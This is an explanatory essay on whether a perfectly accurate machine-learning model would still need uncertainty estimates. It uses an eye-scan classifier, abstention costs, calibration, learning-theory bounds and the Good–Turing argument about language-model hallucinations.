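# Whether a perfectly accurate model would still need uncertainty estimates

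## What "perfectly accurate" and "uncertainty estimate" mean

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into answers using a rule learned from examples. Many models attach a number to each answer for how likely it is to be right, and uncertainty quantification is the study of how to produce and check these numbers. A basic question for the field is whether anyone would need them if the model never made a mistake. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, says briefly that a system that always returned perfect answers would not need confidence estimates, but that no such system can exist in almost any sensible setting because some randomness remains. How good this answer is depends on what "perfect" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

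### The eye-scan classifier

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains uncertainty with the example of a model that uses a scan of a patient's eye to predict whether the retina is diseased. The model is a classifier, which means it sorts inputs into categories, in this case "healthy" and "diseased". Clinics already use such systems to look for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss.

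The input, x, is the scan, and the label, y, is the answer recorded as correct for that scan. For eye scans, a doctor usually records the label. Doctors disagree, so Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared ways of settling their disagreements. Mucsányi and colleagues define the task as the true distribution of labels given the input, P(Y | X = x). In the clinic, this means that for every possible scan, some share of patients with exactly that scan have the disease. That share may be close to 0 or 1 for a sharp image, but can lie anywhere in between for a blurred one.

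Developers collect labelled scans into a training set. The learning algorithm has a set of rules it can choose from, called the hypothesis class, and picks one that fits those examples well. The developers hold back other labelled scans as a test set. Both sets come from the training distribution, which is the source of patients, cameras and labels. The deployment distribution is the corresponding source in the clinic where doctors use the model.

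The error rate of a classifier f on a distribution P is the probability that its answer is wrong on an input from that distribution:

error rate = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

Accuracy is one minus the error rate. Nobody can observe the error rate directly, because it covers future patients as well. Developers can only count mistakes on the scans they have. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same distinction between "risk", the expected loss over the whole distribution, and "empirical risk", the average loss on the training data, which is only an estimate of the risk.

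### Four things called perfect

A classifier is perfect on the test set if it gets every scan in that set right. This is the only one of the four kinds of perfection that we can check by counting, but it is a weak standard. A model that misreads one scan in a thousand still has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of making no mistakes on a test of 1,000 scans.

A published error rate of zero may also apply to only one kind of mistake. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a working system checked on 4,537 randomly sampled patients, with a "clinically important miss rate" of 0% for the most advanced grades of the disease. The system recognised 97.0% of the severe cases as severe and correctly graded 96.4% of the other patients as less than severe. The miss rate was 0% because the system graded the severe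 cases it missed as moderate. That is good for the patients, but the result comes from one sample, and the system still made many other mistakes.

A classifier is perfect on the training distribution if its error rate there is zero. That distribution covers every scan its source could be expected to produce, whether or not the classifier was tested on it. If all the training scans came from one make of camera, the classifier could be right on every scan from that make and wrong on every scan from a hospital with different equipment, and its error rate on the training distribution would still be zero. Rudner and Toner use a change of hospital and equipment to illustrate distribution shift, which is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. Concern about such differences is one reason researchers run field studies like *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven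 Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*.

A classifier is perfect in deployment if its error rate is zero on the deployment distribution, even if it makes errors on the training distribution. For example, a model that misclassifies only faint, early disease makes no mistakes in a clinic whose patients all have either advanced disease or plainly healthy eyes. A claim that a model is perfect in deployment should specify where and when, since the clinic may start to admit other patients next year.

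Finally, a classifier is perfect in its probabilities if for every scan it outputs exactly P(Y | X = x). Take a scan with a certain faint smudge, and suppose that 70% of the patients with that scan have the disease. The perfect output is 0.7. The best single answer is "diseased", and it is wrong for three patients in ten. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the rule that picks the best answer for each input the pointwise Bayes predictor. If all mistakes count equally, its error rate is the average, over patients, of

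1 − max P(y | x)

where the maximum runs over the possible answers y. This average is zero only if practically every scan settles the diagnosis. Exact probabilities are therefore compatible with a good many wrong answers. A classifier could also fail the other way round, by giving every patient the right answer with a probability of 60% attached. Its error rate would be zero and its probabilities would be badly off.

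### Confidence in a single answer

Mucsányi and colleagues define the quantity of interest as

c(x) = P( f(x) is correct )

the probability that the answer given for input x is right. They call it "predictive uncertainty", which is confusing, as a high value means little uncertainty; "confidence" is the plainer word. An uncertainty estimate is a number, set or distribution that accompanies an answer and conveys how likely it is to be right. For the smudged scan it could be the number 0.7 next to the answer "diseased". It could also be a prediction set, a set of answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability such as 95%, and here the set would have to contain both answers.

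Confidence, c(x), applies to a single scan, and its average over the whole distribution is the classifier's accuracy. It can vary widely from scan to scan. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy may have a 99% chance of being right on nine-tenths of the scans and a 59% chance on the remaining tenth. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that a physician wants to know how likely a particular patient is to have a critical condition, and that she cannot learn this from the classifier's overall accuracy.

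Most classifiers produce a score for each category, and the scores add up to one. Rudner and Toner warn against reading these scores as probabilities. Training rewards accurate outputs above all, so an answer with a score of 99.9% is not necessarily right more often than one with a score of 95%. The scores also have to add up to one even if the input belongs to none of the categories, so a classifier that sorts images into "healthy" and "diseased" would still divide its score between the two when given a photograph of a thumb.

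The standard check on the numbers is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. A model that gives 200 answers with 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if 160 of them are right, and overconfident if only 120 are. Calibration is a much weaker property than having perfect probabilities. In a population where one person in ten has the disease, a model that outputs "healthy, 90%" for every scan is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor find the sick patients.

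One use of a model's confidence is abstention, which means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. Mucsányi and colleagues assign penalties for the eye-scan case: 0 for a right answer, 10 for calling a diseased eye healthy, 1 for calling a healthy eye diseased, and 0.5 for abstaining. If p is the probability of disease, the expected penalty is 10p for answering "healthy", 1 − p for answering "diseased", and 0.5 for abstaining. "Healthy" therefore has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 5%, and "diseased" has the lowest when p is above 50%. Cases in between should go to a doctor.

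Rudner and Toner compare one patient whose scan indicates a 0.1% chance of disease with another whose scan indicates 30%. A bare label treats the two patients alike, because neither scan would count as "likely diseased". Under the costs above, the patient at 0.1% gets the answer "healthy", at an expected cost of 0.01. For the patient at 30%, that answer would have an expected cost of 3, so referral is the best choice. These choices depend on the probabilities being sound. If the model outputs 1% when the true probability is 20%, it will answer "healthy" at an expected cost of 2, four times the cost of a referral.

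Coverage is the share of inputs a model answers when it is allowed to abstain. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band et al., 2022) tests eye-scan models by sending the images they are most uncertain about to an expert and scoring the models on the rest. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 scans, and 40 of them are among the 100 scans with the lowest confidence. Referring those 100 scans leaves 10 mistakes in 900 answers, which lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1.1% at 90% coverage. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, referring 100 scans would remove only about five mistakes and the error rate would stay at about 5%.

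### Where the doubt comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects, because the same input can have more than one answer. The smudged scan is an example. If seven out of ten patients with such a scan have the disease, a developer can roughly estimate the share at 70%. Data from ten thousand patients would make the estimate much more precise, but the next patient's diagnosis would be just as uncertain as before.

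Epistemic uncertainty arises when several rules fit the data but disagree on new inputs. Suppose the disease shows as small red spots, and in the training set every healthy eye has at most four and every diseased eye has at least eight. If the hypothesis class consists of rules that call an eye diseased from some number of spots upwards, then cut-offs of five, six, seven and eight all fit the data without a mistake. For a new eye with six spots, two of these rules give "diseased" and two give "healthy". One labelled example of an eye with six spots would rule out two of the rules and remove the uncertainty about the new eye.

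Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Uncertainty about whether a coin will land on heads or tails is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic, because a dictionary can resolve it. Someone who knows no Swahili might give 50% in both cases, so we can't tell from the number alone which kind of uncertainty it reflects. The kind doesn't affect the cost calculation above, which uses only the total, but it does affect what to do next. Another kind of examination may help with a smudged scan, while more labelled scans will help with the eye that has six spots.

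They have to be the right scans, though. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two kinds of input, where all the training data are of the first kind and a hidden coin flip fixes the label of the second. More training data of the first kind never reduces the uncertainty about the second, which stays at one bit, but a single labelled example of the second kind removes it completely. A clinic that trains its model on scans from one camera and then buys a different one could be in a similar position.

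Researchers dispute whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound. One reason is that the definitions conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list seven schools of thought in *Position*. If a learner has narrowed the probability of disease to either 0 or 1, for example, its epistemic uncertainty is maximal under definitions that measure how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to minimal under definitions that count how many remain. Another reason is that what counts as irreducible depends on what one can measure. Gruber and colleagues illustrate this with a die roll, which is random until somebody records the die's starting position and every movement.

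### The model's uncertainty and the user's

Everything so far concerns the number that comes with the answer. The doctor may also be uncertain about the model, which is a separate matter. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) stress that a model's uncertainty is a property of its own predictive distribution, which may not match reality, and that it doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone should trust the model. They argue that deciding whether to trust it requires comparing its predictions with something outside the model.

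Suppose the classifier outputs "healthy, 99.9%" and the doctor knows that the clinic replaced its camera last week. She thinks it 80% likely that the model works as well as before, and 20% likely that the new camera has cut the chance of a right answer to 70%. Her confidence in the answer is then 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.7, or about 94%. That leaves a 6% chance of disease, which at the costs given earlier is enough to refer a patient she would have sent home if she had relied on the model's 99.9%. Her confidence could reasonably be lower than the model's even if the model were right about every patient the clinic will ever see, because she might have watched it handle only a few hundred of them.

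### The question

A model that is perfect only on its test set, or only on the training distribution, can still make mistakes in the clinic, so its accuracy there doesn't justify dropping the uncertainty estimate. If a model's probabilities are perfect, they already are uncertainty estimates. The hard question is whether people who rely on a model that makes no errors in deployment would still have any use for an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

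## The case that a model which is always right needs no uncertainty estimate

Mucsányi and colleagues say that a perfectly accurate model would not need uncertainty estimates. In their view, users need these estimates when a model's outputs "cannot be treated equally" because some deserve more trust than others. If every answer were right, users could trust them all equally. They write that their whole subject would "become useless" if AI systems ever reached that level of accuracy.

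People make the same argument about language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists as a misconception the claim that improving accuracy will eliminate hallucinations "because a 100% accurate model never hallucinates". OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions have no answer a model could find. It doesn't dispute that a 100% accurate model would never hallucinate, which follows from its definition of a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true. The post even says that models with near-perfect accuracy on simple tests "thereby eliminate hallucinations" on those tests.

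Abstaining can reduce the number of wrong answers a model gives. In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its accuracy was two points lower, but it made about a third as many mistakes. If a model that could answer every question correctly abstained on 52% of them, it would withhold that many right answers and prevent no mistakes.

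### Recht's doubts about prediction bands

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that many uncertainty estimates are useful, for reasons that don't depend on the model being perfect. He criticises conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate, such as 95%. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises his criticisms and replies to them. One criticism is that the guaranteed rate is an average over all cases, while a doctor, for example, wants a guarantee for the patient she is treating. Another is that people can often correct a bad decision later. When they can, Recht writes, "point predictions coupled with subsequent action are enough to achieve nearly optimal decisions". A point prediction is a single answer without an uncertainty estimate.

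Recht's argument depends on mistakes doing little harm before they are corrected. In the eye-scan example from the previous section, a missed disease carries a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and an abstention 0.5. Suppose that the clinic sees every patient again a month later, and that the loss from a disease missed today is then only 0.4. Answering "healthy" has an average loss of at most 0.4, which is always less than the loss from abstaining, so the clinic can stop referring uncertain cases. If a patient would lose her sight during that month, the loss is still 10 and the clinic still has reason to refer uncertain cases. A commenter on Hullman's post thought that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, because the choices that remain after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than those available at the start.

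The statistician Andrew Gelman, also commenting there, makes a similar distinction. He accepts that recommendations without uncertainty may be enough for a long sequence of small decisions that people can keep adjusting, but not for one big decision. His example is an election forecast that gives a candidate 49% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The point prediction is that she loses, but if the errors follow a bell curve, she still has about a 37% chance of winning. A campaign deciding where to spend its money would want to know that.

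Hullman's own reply is that seeing a set of possible answers can help people think more broadly. A hurried doctor, for example, may notice a diagnosis that she would have overlooked if the model had shown only its top answer. A follow-up post, *Conformal prediction and people* (2024), adds that even an estimate with poor guarantees can be useful in this way. But these benefits all depend on the model's top answer sometimes being wrong, because otherwise the alternatives would only distract the doctor.

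Recht also makes a more general complaint in *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025). He credits the success of machine learning to shared data, code that anyone can rerun and competitive testing, which he calls powerful tools for mitigating uncertainty, and he is puzzled that many people around the field would rather develop more statistical tests than find out why this practice works so well. His complaint is about how researchers should compare models. A doctor could agree with it and still want to know how far to trust a model's answer for one patient, unless the model made no errors.

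### Why the estimate would change nothing

Accuracy is the average of the confidence c(x), and no probability can be greater than 1, so an average of exactly 1 requires c(x) = 1 for every input, except perhaps for inputs that have zero probability of occurring. A classifier with 95% accuracy can be close to a coin toss for some patients, but a guarantee of 100% on average is also a guarantee of 100% for each patient, so Recht's complaint about averages doesn't apply to a perfect classifier.

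Now return to the eye-scan costs, under which abstaining is the best choice only when p, the probability of disease, lies between 0.05 and 0.5. The expected costs at a few values of p look like this:

| Probability of disease | Answer "healthy" | Answer "diseased" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

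If the model is always right, p is 0 for every patient it calls healthy and 1 for every patient it calls diseased, so only the top and bottom rows apply. In both rows, the model's answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5, so the model should never abstain. Its confidence is always 100%, so the clinic could delete that number from every report without changing any patient's treatment.

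This argument doesn't depend on the particular costs. If a missed disease costs 10,000, the clinic should accept "healthy" only when p is below 0.005%, and a p of zero still qualifies. The clinic could also add other options, such as a second scan or immediate treatment. The best option may depend on the patient's age or other conditions, which the doctor would still need to know, but the doctor would need no information about the diagnosis beyond the model's answer.

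Under the costs in the table, the clinic also uses the probability to choose between the two answers. Suppose doctors are so busy that a referral costs 0.95. Abstaining is then never the best choice, because one of the two answers always has an expected cost of 0.91 or less. The clinic would still want to know p, since it should switch from "healthy" to "diseased" at p = 1/11, or about 9%, well before disease becomes the more likely diagnosis. So the case against the estimate can't rest on abstention alone. With an error-free model, the clinic doesn't need the estimate to choose an answer either, because p is never near 9%.

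*Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a blog post about experts who use model predictions, says that someone who has only a calibrated probability to go on can't do better than to treat it as the true one. Someone who knows more about the case might do better. For instance, a doctor who knows that her patient has had diabetes for thirty years could reasonably put his risk above a model's 4% and refer him. But if the model is never wrong, it is also right about patients with thirty years of diabetes. Nothing true that the doctor learns can lower the probability that its answer is right, so overruling the model would always be a mistake.

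Other measures of uncertainty also collapse in this case. Prijatelj, McCurrie and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Evaluation Framework for Subjectively Annotated Visual Recognition Tasks*, ask which values a predictor confuses with a given label. They define its epistemic uncertainty as the conditional entropy

H(Ŷ | Y)

where Y is the accepted label and Ŷ is the model's output. It measures how unpredictable the output remains to someone who already knows the right answer. If the output always equals the label, nothing is left to predict and the entropy is zero. The reverse doesn't hold. A classifier that called every healthy eye diseased and every diseased eye healthy would also score zero, so a low score can't show that a model is right.

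*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies models that may abstain and measures how far they fall short of the best possible trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The best possible confidence score would rank all of a model's mistakes below its correct answers, so that abstaining removed the mistakes first. If the model has 100% accuracy, there are no mistakes to remove, and a random ranking does equally well. Developers would then have no reason to prefer one way of estimating confidence to another.

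### Going through the uses

The textbook lists ways people use uncertainty estimates. For example, it says that a clinic should call in a human only when the model's confidence is low, and that a robot building cars should stop when it is unsure of its next move, because a wrong one could wreck the car. If the model never made errors, the clinic would never need to call anyone and the robot would never need to stop. Some systems that find objects in photographs first propose between a thousand and a million boxes that might contain something, then discard those with low scores. A perfect detector would propose only boxes that contain something, so it would have none to discard.

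In active learning, another item on the list, developers look for the unlabelled examples on which the model's predictions are most uncertain and pay people to label those first. If the model were already right about all of them, paying for labels would waste money. The textbook's example of tuning a model has 27,000 possible combinations of settings, and engineers use uncertainty to decide which few to try. If a program predicted the result of every combination without error, they could pick the best one and skip the trials.

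A model that is always right would not need an uncertainty estimate to flag unfamiliar inputs, because the warning would be part of its answer. The textbook describes a model trained to recognise the 100 most common skin conditions that is then shown a rare disease outside that list. Low confidence is one way for such a model to signal that none of its categories fits. But a model that had to choose one of the 100 would get this patient wrong, so it wouldn't be perfect. An error-free model needs "none of these" as one of its answers and has to give it whenever that is correct. The same goes for a shopping app that receives a photo with no product in it.

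In one of these situations, people still ask for a confidence estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues recall business meetings in which another team refused to connect an AI system to its software unless the system reported how sure it was. A perfect model could meet that requirement by reporting 100% every time.

A less accurate uncertainty estimate could do harm. Take the classifier from the previous section that is always right but attaches a probability of 60% to every answer. For each healthy patient, it reports a 40% chance of disease. Under the table, the clinic should abstain at that probability, so it takes a loss of 0.5 to refer someone the model had already diagnosed correctly. If 900 of its 1,000 patients are healthy, these referrals add up to a loss of 450, whereas the clinic would have lost nothing by ignoring the estimate and following the model's answers. Rabanser also describes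 how someone could deliberately manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to deny people service while its accuracy stays high.

Conformal prediction would fix the classifier that assigns 60% to each of its answers. The developer scores each held-out scan by subtracting the probability the model gave the true label from 1. The score is always 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the cut-off is also 0.4. For a new scan, the model's answer scores 0.4 and goes into the prediction set, while the other label scores 0.6 and stays out. Every patient gets a set containing only the correct label, which is the same answer the doctor had before the procedure.

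### Chow's rule

The idea of a threshold for abstaining is much older than the textbook's table. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines for reading printed characters, set out the general form in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that every mistake costs the same, that a right answer costs nothing, and that rejecting an input costs a fraction t of a mistake. Chow's rule is to reject the input x when

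max P(y | x) < 1 − t

where the maximum runs over the possible answers. If a misread character costs ten times as much as sending it to a clerk, t is 0.1 and the machine should reject any character that it can't identify with at least 90% probability.

The eye-scan table needs two thresholds because its two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. A clinic that uses it should refer a patient whom the model calls healthy with 90% confidence, but accept the answer "diseased" at only 60%. Chow's rule would treat the 90% answer as safer.

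If the probabilities are exact, a perfect recogniser gives the right answer a probability of 1. The rule would reject an input only if 1 were smaller than 1 − t, which would require t to be negative, meaning that rejecting an input was better than recognising it correctly. Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without counting mistakes. For example, characters that the machine would reject at a threshold of 0.10 but accept at 0.11 have a chance of error between 10% and 11%. Adding up the expected errors from all such groups gives the total error rate. A machine that rejects nothing at any threshold above zero has no such groups, so its error rate is zero. This works only if the machine's probabilities are correct, because a machine that reported 100% for every answer would also reject nothing, however often it was wrong.

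### Does a probability of 0 or 1 make sense?

In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport claimed that whether a young delinquent would offend again was 100% certain one way or the other, and that anyone who knew all the causes could predict it perfectly, "barring environmental accidents". Allport thought the rate of reoffending in the population was irrelevant. His view contradicts a possible objection, that nobody's risk of disease is ever exactly 0 or 1. Recht (2025) discusses the passage in *The Actuary's Final Word* and agrees that every case is unique, but thinks it too strong to conclude that we can never infer anything about a person from the group he belongs to.

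Allport's picture is mathematically possible. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that every true individual probability could be 0 or 1, according to whether the event happens. It compares a world where the chance of rain is one half every day with a world where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. We can't tell from past weather data alone which of the two we live in.

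Even if every outcome is already determined, a model may not be able to predict it perfectly. Allport's certainty requires knowing all the causes, whereas the p in the cost table is the probability given the scan. A patient with a smudged scan either has the disease or doesn't, but p can still be 0.7 because the scan doesn't show which. For p to be 0 or 1 every time, each input has to contain enough information to determine the answer, and someone has to have found the rule that correctly derives the answer from it.

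### Solved games and proved programs

Some systems are always right. Chess programmers have built tables that give the exact result, with best play, of every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. A program builds these tables by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

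A chess engine normally scores a position by how good its chances look. Once the position is in the endgame tables, the engine can look up the result instead, and a confidence figure beside that result would add nothing useful. Positions with nine pieces aren't in the tables, but the engine can detect this by counting the pieces, without estimating its uncertainty.

The guarantee holds only if the code is right, the stored data is intact, and the game follows the rules that the programmers used. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some winning endgames take longer than that, and the widely used tables that Eugene Nalimov created ignore the rule, so a position they list as a win may be a draw in a real tournament.

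Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions, too many to list. After a computation begun in 1989, Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They built tables for all positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and searched forward from the opening until they reached the tables. They could skip most of the game because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The result is therefore narrower than the title suggests, since it gives each side a way to avoid losing from the normal starting position but doesn't give the right result for every position that two careless players might reach.

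For computer programs, engineers can sometimes replace a list of cases with a mathematical proof that covers them all. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code of an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls access to the hardware, behaves as its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of lower-level code were correct. Such a proof also guarantees only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

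Each of these systems got its guarantee because people wrote down the complete rules of a game, or a complete specification, and then checked every case that mattered or proved something about all of them. None got it by learning from examples. No one can do the same for eye scans, because no one has a list of all possible scans with the right diagnoses or a definition of disease in terms of pixels. If training on examples could instead produce a model whose error rate in the clinic really was zero, the argument from the cost table would apply in full and an uncertainty estimate would change no decision. Mucsányi and colleagues and OpenAI don't contest that conclusion, but they dispute the premise that a model could reach zero error this way.

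## The argument that finite training data cannot give a perfect model

Every training set is finite, which is one reason to doubt that training could produce an error-free model. A finite set of examples usually fits many rules, and the examples don't show which one is right. This argument is strong for some tasks and fails for others.

### Many rules fit the same data

Suppose a program reduces each eye scan to a number between 0 and 1, and that every eye above a certain cut-off is diseased and every eye below it is healthy. The developers don't know the cut-off. In their training set, the highest reading from a healthy eye is 0.48 and the lowest from a diseased eye is 0.53. Infinitely many cut-offs between those readings, including 0.49 and 0.52, classify every training example correctly, but they give different diagnoses for new patients whose readings fall in that gap.

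A sensible algorithm might choose the midpoint, 0.505. If patients' readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true cut-off is 0.50, the model misclassifies 0.5% of patients. If the true cut-off is at one end of the gap, the model misclassifies 2.5%.

More examples help, but each one helps less than the last. Only an example inside the gap can rule out any of the remaining cut-offs, and only one new example in 20 falls there. If one falls at 0.50 and the eye is diseased, the gap shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.50, and only one new example in 50 will fall inside it. In general, n evenly spread examples leave a gap of about 2/n on average, and the midpoint rule then has an average error rate of about 1/(2n). That is 1.25% with 40 examples and 0.0125% with 4,000. The gap never closes, because there are always more numbers between any two different readings.

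The range of cut-offs that fit the data can narrow to one if the readings take only discrete values. In the red-spot example from the first section, spots were counted in whole numbers, and four cut-offs fitted the data: five, six, seven and eight. The developers can find the right one with two more examples, by labelling an eye with six spots and then one with five or seven, depending on the first label.

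Even when the gap remains, it may cause no mistakes. Suppose the disease changes the reading so much that no patient ever has a reading between 0.48 and 0.53. Every cut-off in that range is then perfect in the clinic. With 200 examples spread evenly over the remaining readings, the midpoint rule would put the cut-off outside this range for only about 2 training sets in 100,000. So the fact that many rules fit the data doesn't show that the chosen one will make mistakes, because the rules may agree about every patient who might turn up.

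### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the cut-off example, the developers knew that a single cut-off separates the healthy eyes from the diseased ones. The no-free-lunch theorems describe what a learning algorithm can achieve without any such knowledge. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two could turn out in four ways. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one case, both are wrong in another, and only one is right in the remaining two. Averaged over the four cases, half the predictions are wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin.

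Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a version of this argument in their 2014 textbook that applies to any learning algorithm. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report it, if the algorithm learns from a sample no larger than half the number of possible inputs, there is always some task on which its expected error rate is at least 1/4, although another algorithm would make no errors on that task.

To prove the theorem, suppose there are 2,000 possible scans, all equally likely, and the algorithm sees 1,000 examples, so at least 1,000 scans remain unseen. Consider every possible way of labelling the 2,000 scans as healthy or diseased. For any unseen scan, the algorithm's answer is wrong under half of the labellings that agree with the training data. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm therefore gets half of the unseen scans wrong. These are at least half of all scans, so its average error rate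 is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must give an error rate that high. The other algorithm in the theorem always outputs this labelling, whatever data it receives.

The limit on the sample size hardly matters in practice, because no training set will cover half of the possible inputs even for tiny images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels.

The theorem is limited to the worst case. For each algorithm, there is at least one task on which it does badly, and someone can pick that task after seeing how the algorithm works. The theorem doesn't show that reading eye scans, or any other task people care about, is such a task.

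### A lower bound that falls as one over the sample size

Another standard result in learning theory is a lower bound on the error rate that shrinks as the sample grows. The simplest version needs only two kinds of scan. Suppose that an algorithm receives n examples, that a rare kind of scan turns up with probability 1/n, and that all other patients have a common kind whose label is already known. The chance that the rare kind is missing from all n examples is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The algorithm then has to guess its label, and for at least one of the two possible labels it will be wrong at least half the time. Its expected error rate in that case is therefore at least

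1/n × 0.37 × 1/2 ≈ 0.18/n

With 1,000 examples this is about one mistake in 5,400 patients, and with a million examples it is about one in 5.4 million.

The bound rises to about 0.18d/n if the hypothesis class is rich enough to label d rare scans in every possible way. The largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. A class with a dimension in the millions may need an impractical number of training examples.

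The worst-case task here changes with the sample size. The rare scan has a frequency of one in 1,000 when there are 1,000 examples, and one in a million when there are a million. If its frequency stays at one in 1,000 and the developers collect 10,000 examples, the chance that they miss it is only about 0.005%. Otherwise they learn its label and the model makes no errors. So no sample size is large enough for every task, but a particular task may well have a sample size that is almost certain to be enough. In the cut-off example with evenly spread readings, however, the task stays fixed and the error falls as one over n, never reaching zero.

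### Estimating what the sample has missed

In both of these results, the right rule may be a simple one that an algorithm could find by luck, but some facts follow no rule. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's, so a model can reliably give that birthday only if it was in the training data. How often the model fails on such questions depends on how often people ask about someone missing from that data.

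Alan Turing found a way to estimate from a sample the probability that the next item will be new, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Suppose a sample contains ten statements about birthdays, of which five are about Einstein, three are about a local politician, and two are about different people who are each mentioned once. The estimate is 2/10, so the next statement has about a one in five chance of being about someone new.

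This works because leaving out each of the ten statements in turn gives ten small trials of how often a statement is new. Only a statement about one of the two people mentioned once would have been new to someone who had read just the other nine, so the omitted statement is new in two of the ten trials.

The estimate is crude for ten statements but very good for large samples. According to a guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the difference between the estimate and the true probability is, with 99% probability, at most

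1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N)

where N is the sample size. For a million statements, this is about 0.6 percentage points.

### Errors and facts seen once

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the Good–Turing estimate to show that pretrained language models will make errors. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. OpenAI released an earlier version of the paper, with the same theorem, in 2025.

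The first step is to turn the language model into a classifier. Imagine a test that consists half of valid statements and half of plausible false ones, where the task is to say which are which. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so one can use it for this test by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

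err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model generates statements that it rates above the threshold with how often such statements occur in real text. If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones at all, it gets about half of the test wrong, and the bound on err is close to 100%.

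The second step applies this to facts without a pattern. Let the singleton rate, sr, be the share of the N training examples that answer a question which no other training example answers. Then, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a training set in which 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That leaves out the correction terms, which can be large. The theorem also has an upper bound, which a particular well-calibrated model achieves. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the two bounds are:

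| Training examples (N) | Error rate of any model is at least | Error rate of the best model is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no useful bound | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The theorem is about errors on facts missing from the training data, though it is easy to misread as a claim that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. The model that achieves the upper bound memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear once, and gets all of them right. When it answers any other question instead of abstaining, it picks one of the 365 dates at random and is nearly always wrong. The facts seen once matter only because their number is a good estimate of how often unseen ones will come up.

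No algorithm can do much better, because the training data contain no information about the missing answers. In the proof, one can imagine that the unseen people's birthdays are drawn at random only after training, so no training method could help a model predict them.

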